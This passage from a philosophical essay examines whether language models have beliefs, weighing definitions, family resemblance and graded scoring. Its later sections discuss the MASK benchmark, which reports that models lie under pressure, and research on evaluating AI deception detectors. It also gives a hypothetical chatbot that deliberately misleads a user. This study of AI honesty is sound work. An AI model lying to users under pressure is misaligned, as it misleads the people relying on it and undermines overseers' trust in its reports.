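Congdon's other criticism would make the term less useful even for prediction. He says that a prompt telling a model to act as a villain inverts its quasi-beliefs at once, and that a state so easily inverted is just a prediction fitted to its context. But a model playing a villain who wants Ana to miss the library must keep track of the library's location to send her the wrong way reliably. The best interpretation may be that the prompt has changed the model's quasi-desire but not its quasi-belief about the library. If it sent her to random streets, including Station Road, Congdon would have a stronger case. Chalmers accepts that models are too inconsistent on some subjects to have quasi-beliefs about them, but thinks they are consistent enough on others.

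Replacing "belief" with another term can restart the same argument. In the dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a speaker replaces "beliefs" with "probability distribution", then tries "belief-like representation" and "risk representations", and someone in the audience objects each time. "Quasi-belief" is more clearly defined than these terms, but people can easily slip from leaving open whether chatbots have beliefs to saying that they have only quasi-beliefs. That further claim needs an argument that the definition doesn't supply.

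The term "quasi-belief" does not remove the borderline cases either. It lets Chalmers set aside whether being interpretable is enough for belief, but it leaves open when something is interpretable enough. The phrase "an appropriate scheme of interpretation" serves much the same purpose as McCarthy's "reasonably good" belief predicates and is just as vague. The model that calculated with an inverse-cube law of gravity but rejected the law when criticising a text is no easier to classify as a quasi-believer than as a believer.

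Whether we can postpone the other question depends on why we are asking. Suppose the chatbot reads on the library's website that the move never happened, but sends Ana to Station Road anyway. An engineer can say that the chatbot contradicted its quasi-belief, and look for the cause. But if Ana asks whether the chatbot lied to her, as Ben might have, the engineer will need to know whether a quasi-belief is enough for a lie.

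## Choosing between a definition, a family of cases and a scale

An engineer who has to tell someone whether a chatbot lied needs a criterion for belief that works on real systems. The criterion could be a definition, with conditions that all beliefs and only beliefs meet. It could be a list of signs, with a rule that a system believes something if it shows enough of them. It could also be a comparison with a clear example of a believer, or a single score that combines all our measurements.

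### Definitions, signs and model cases

A definition would give the firmest answers. Suppose we say that a system believes a claim if and only if it has a record of the claim and uses that record in every relevant decision. A programmer could check the reservation program against this definition in an afternoon. But people often fail the test. Someone who believes that a shop shuts at six may forget this once and arrive at half past. We could add exceptions for forgetfulness, distraction and so on, but the list has no obvious end. Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, says one could plausibly argue that two and a half thousand years of attempts to write such definitions haven't produced one for anything interesting.

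Ludwig Wittgenstein offered a possible explanation in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). People use the word "game" for chess, football and a child throwing a ball against a wall. Chess and football have winners and losers, and football and the child's game involve a ball, but there may be no feature that all games share. Wittgenstein called such overlapping similarities family resemblance, as when one sister has her mother's nose and another has her walk. If belief is like this, we could be right to say that dogs, programs and people all believe things without ever finding a feature that makes them all believers.

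A list of signs turns this idea into a test, usually called a cluster. Suppose a system must have at least three of four signs of belief. No single sign is then essential, but any two systems that pass share at least two signs. If only two signs were required, one system could pass with the first pair and another with the second, and they would share none. The number of signs required therefore determines how closely the members of the family must resemble one another. Wittgenstein set no such number. "At least three of these four" is itself a necessary and sufficient condition, but it allows several ways of being a believer.

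Comparing a system with a model case doesn't require a complete list of criteria in advance. Stich reports that people are quicker to judge that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is, and that they rate robins as more typical. Psychologists suggested that this is because people compare an animal's features with those of a typical bird, few of which are essential. This approach works well for unusual cases, but we have to choose the model case and decide which similarities matter. A single score makes systems easiest to compare, but it hides splits like the one in the model trained on the inverse-cube law.

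### Stich's comparison with ourselves

For Stich, the model case is the person describing the belief. Someone who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" acts out saying "lead floats on mercury" without asserting it, and claims that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would normally lie behind those words if the speaker meant them. Quine had described such reports in much the same way, and noted that we even find words for what we imagine to be a mouse's state of mind.

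Stich thought that the similarity had to come in degrees because of cases like Mrs T, an elderly woman who was losing her memory. As a young woman she had been shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901. Shortly before her death she could still say that he had been assassinated, but she didn't know whether assassinated people die, or whether she herself was dead. Stich thought that she had clearly once believed that McKinley was assassinated and clearly didn't by the end, but that there was no natural point in between at which she stopped.

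Which similarities matter also depends on the context. The Soviet Union was more like Canada than Cuba if the subject was climate, and more like Cuba if it was politics. Stich imagines two quiz show producers who don't want a girl, Alice, to win the grand prize and are choosing a question for her. One suggests asking what E equals in Einstein's equation. The other objects that she knows that E = mc². The objection sounds natural even if Alice has only memorised the formula. But if she needed the formula to solve a physics problem, we would be inclined to say that she didn't believe it at all.

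Stich distinguishes three ways in which two beliefs can be alike: having similar causes and effects, sitting among similar beliefs, and being about the same things. By the end, Mrs T had almost none of the beliefs that surround our belief that McKinley was assassinated. A language model that says McKinley was assassinated is much more like us in this respect, since it can usually add that he was president and that he died. It is less clear how far the causes and effects of its state resemble those of ours. On Stich's account, a history student could therefore reasonably say that the model believes McKinley was assassinated, while a psychologist comparing how models and people learn could reasonably hesitate to say so.

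In 1983 Stich concluded from this that a science that aims to explain behaviour shouldn't classify mental states by descriptions of belief, since such descriptions are vague and depend on the context and on who is giving them. Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, points out that this thesis about science doesn't entail that there are no beliefs. But he had taken that possibility seriously, and Egan (2009) says he used to be an eliminativist, someone who denies that beliefs exist.

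The obvious reply is that sciences using the concept of belief are doing well. Psychologists have learned much about how people form mistaken beliefs and how children come to understand what others believe. Stich accepts this in *Replies to Critics* and says he had naively expected all serious psychology to turn into theories of computation. Egan argues that even those theories must specify what a system's states represent, because otherwise nobody could tell that a mathematical process amounts to, say, seeing. Stich answers that this may be a different kind of representation from the everyday one. He remains puzzled about how psychologists get good results from a concept as vague as belief.

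Fixing the context may be part of how researchers work with vague words. Whether a school is "near" depends on who is asking, but researchers who define "near" as within 500 metres can find out whether children who live near a school are more likely to walk there. Likewise, psychologists can tell every child the same story and ask where a character will look for a toy. This makes the results comparable, though the everyday word stays vague. Another definition may give different results, so researchers have to say which one they used.

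Stich also came to doubt the evidence he had used for the 1983 account, mostly his own intuitions and those of a few colleagues and students. Hewson reports experiments suggesting that people's ordinary concept of belief depends only on what is in the believer's head. If so, Stich was wrong to include what a belief is about as a separate kind of similarity. This would not affect the argument from Mrs T, because what changed in her case was in her head.

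### Five cases and two weightings

We can try out a graded criterion by scoring five cases on four signs, from 0 (absent) to 3 (as strong as in an ordinary human belief). "Survives challenge" means the system can take in an objection and keep the belief when the objection contains no new evidence. The scores are illustrative, not measurements.

| Case and possible belief | Guides action | Fits with other beliefs | Survives challenge | Responds to evidence | Total with action and evidence doubled (out of 18) | Total with fit and challenge doubled (out of 18) |
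|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: the room is too cold | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Fido: the bone is in her left hand | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| Reservation program: flight 12 has a free seat | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| Inverse-cube model: gravity falls with the cube of distance | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Kidney-screening model: this patient is probably healthy | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 13 |

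Someone who wants to predict what a system will do has good reason to count action and evidence double, while someone who wants to reason with it might double challenge and fit instead. Fido and the reservation program have the same scores for action and challenge, so Fido ranks higher whenever evidence counts for more than fit, as in the first weighting, and lower whenever it counts for less, as in the second.

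There may be no correct way to weight the criteria. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that people follow many standards when they attribute beliefs, and that interpretationists should accept that what someone believes can be indeterminate between one attributor and another. If the child and the airline's programmer disagree about whether Fido or the program is the better example of a believer, neither is necessarily mistaken.

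Some results hold whatever the weights. The inverse-cube model never overtakes the reservation program, because it doesn't score higher on any sign. The thermostat never overtakes any other system. It would reach half marks only if guiding action counted more than three times as much as fit and challenge combined, which would mean almost ignoring two of the four signs. So people who disagree about the weights, but take all four signs seriously, can agree that the thermostat is not a clear case of belief. This applies the supervaluationist's idea to weightings instead of cut-offs.

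The agreement is only as reliable as the scores. The kidney-screening model's 2 for surviving challenge is a guess, since Smolin and Wilder varied their prompts but didn't argue with their models. If the right score were 0, the model would tie with the reservation program on every weighting. The zeros also have different causes. Fido scores 0 because nobody can argue with Fido, while the inverse-cube model scores 0 because it can follow an argument about gravity and gives up its law. Someone choosing a physics tutor would want to know which reason applied.

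### Objections to graded criteria

If half marks are enough for belief, the reservation program passes on both weightings, but only just on the second. It would fail on the second if the pass mark were 10, and nothing about belief seems to favour 9 over 10. Pass marks in driving tests are similarly arbitrary, but they are useful because somebody has to decide who may drive. We can choose a cut-off by asking what would go wrong if it were too high or too low. Smolin and Wilder did this in their prompts with the consequences of missing a disease and of testing a healthy person. We can use such a cut-off to decide when to rely on the system, and move it if the consequences change, but it doesn't show where belief begins.

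A graded criterion is still vague. It replaces the question of where belief begins with the questions of where the borderline cases begin and which weightings are reasonable. Counting action twice as much as evidence seems reasonable, and counting it a hundred times as much doesn't, but there is no exact limit. This vagueness affects some verdicts much more than others. The thermostat fails whether we let one sign count up to two, three or four times as much as any other, so we don't need an exact limit to decide about it. But Fido's place relative to the reservation program changes with the smallest difference between two weights. We should therefore be confident about the thermostat and tentative about Fido's place, which a graded criterion lets us do.

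A more technical problem is that the signs aren't independent. Stich treats similarity of causes and effects as basic, because the other kinds of similarity presuppose some of it. If two signs on our list measure nearly the same thing, we count it twice. If we added a fifth sign, "controls what the system does", which is another name for guiding action, then with equal weights the thermostat's score would rise from 3 out of 12 to 5 out of 15, or from 25 to 33 per cent, though we would have learned nothing new about it. Signs can also conflict. A model that nothing could persuade would survive every challenge, but it wouldn't respond to evidence.

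We can merge signs that duplicate one another and define the rest more carefully, as with the rule that a challenge contains no new evidence. But some connection between the signs is welcome. If a single state produces a system's advice, its bets and its answers to objections, we should expect these to agree, and finding that they do is a reason to believe the state exists. Smolin and Wilder's best evidence was of this kind. The signs are most useful when a system shows some but not others, because we then find out which ones we were relying on.

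Finally, a graded criterion can give everything a score without counting everything as a believer, just as everything has a temperature but not everything is hot. A light switch does something when its position changes, so perhaps it scores 1 for guiding action, but it can have that score without being a believer. McCarthy also required an ascription to carry information. It has to help distinguish a machine's present state from its past or future states, from the state it would have been in under other conditions, or from the states of other machines. Saying that a stone believes every truth fails this test because it doesn't distinguish the stone from any other, or from itself yesterday. The light switch passes, since it is sometimes up and sometimes down. McCarthy's requirement therefore excludes only the emptiest ascriptions, and the switch has to be ruled out by its low score.

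### Deciding whether a model lied

Sometimes we need a yes-or-no answer. If a company's rules forbid its chatbot to lie, someone has to decide whether a particular answer was a lie. Lying is usually defined as saying something one believes to be false, intending someone else to accept it as true. A false answer may be an honest mistake, so whoever decides also has to judge whether the chatbot believed what it said.

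Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a standard test around this definition. They collected 1,500 scenarios that give a model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. Most concern a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 per cent in 2020 (it was 11.4 per cent). They first record what the model says under pressure, then ask it about the same claim three times with a neutral prompt. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two indirect questions about related details.

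Another model reads each response and records which answer it commits to, if any. If the neutral answers all agree, Ren and colleagues treat them as the model's belief and count a statement under pressure that contradicts it as a lie. If the answers disagree, or the model doesn't know, they record "no belief", and no statement it makes about that claim can count as a lie. They also keep evasive answers separate from lies. In one group of scenarios, the prompt supplies the relevant facts, so they skip the neutral questions and assume the model believes them.

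Ren and colleagues use a strict definition of belief for this purpose, requiring a model to give the same answer all five times. A model that tossed a coin for each answer would still pass 1 time in 16. A model that gave its usual answer 95 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, would give it five times running only about 77 per cent of the time, so the test would miss its belief about 23 per cent of the time. Missing a belief is probably a better mistake than finding one that isn't there when the next step is to accuse the model of lying.

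Under pressure, the models of early 2025 often contradicted their answers to neutral questions. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Ren and colleagues checked the automatic verdicts by labelling 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the verdicts 86.4 per cent of the time.

The rule about disagreement affects the test's results for larger models. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The honesty score is the share of all cases without a lie, so cases in which a model has no consistent belief also raise it. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, lied in only 13.1 per cent of cases, but it was clearly honest in only 13.9 per cent. In the remaining 73 per cent it evaded the question, refused to answer or had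 no consistent belief.

Suppose a small model has a belief in 40 cases out of 100 and lies in 16, while a large one has a belief in 90 and lies in 45. They lie in 16 and 45 per cent of all cases, but in 40 and 50 per cent of the cases where they have a belief and so could lie. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, the link between computation and dishonesty became weaker. It disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied at least once in ten attempts at the same scenario. The way researchers treat inconsistent answers can therefore change whether they find that larger models are less honest.

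It is also unclear why the neutral answers should count as the belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that we often have no clear grounds for deciding which of two statements by a text-only model expresses its belief. We usually work out what a person or an animal believes from what it does and what it wants. If a man says his safe is empty but checks its lock every night, we infer from the checking that he thinks there is something inside. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety. Researchers don't know what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are further statements.

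The pressure may also have turned the conversation into a performance. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent who knows about an incident at a secure facility, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count this as a lie, although an actor who speaks such a line isn't lying. When the DeepMind researchers asked Google's models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, the larger and newer models mostly found them much less plausible than prompts from real users. Asking the question may have made the models more suspicious.

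A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think it may have genuinely changed its belief about its identity. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding scenarios that claim there is new evidence. But if beliefs belong to an instance of a model, as in the case of Ana and Ben, there is a further problem. The neutral questions go to one instance and the prompts that apply pressure go to another, which may not share the first one's belief.

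Ren and colleagues have some evidence that the two usually match. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they continued the same conversation with a question designed to remove the pressure, and asked whether its earlier answer had been true. In the cases they had labelled as honest or lying, its replies agreed with the label 83.6 per cent of the time. This makes it less likely that the pressure had changed the model's belief. It doesn't rule out that the model was playing a role, because it could also drop the role afterwards and say that its earlier answer was false.

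Looking inside the model might help. Stich thought that common sense expects sincere statements to share a typical kind of cause, which is why a reliable lie detector seems possible in principle. It is not known whether language models' sincere statements share such a cause, and a model might produce false statements in many unrelated ways. Researchers who want to test a detector also need examples they already know are lies, which brings back the original problem of deciding what the model believes.

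The DeepMind researchers think it may be easier to judge models that can act as well as talk. Suppose Ana's chatbot reads that the library never moved, tells her to take her book to Station Road, and sends its own courier to Mill Lane with another book for the same library. The courier's destination gives us a reason to think the chatbot believes the library is at Mill Lane. We may still not know its exact belief, which might be that the council cancelled the move or that the library moved and then moved back. But telling Ana to go to Station Road conflicts with both, so the engineer doesn't have to choose between them before asking whether the chatbot meant to mislead her.
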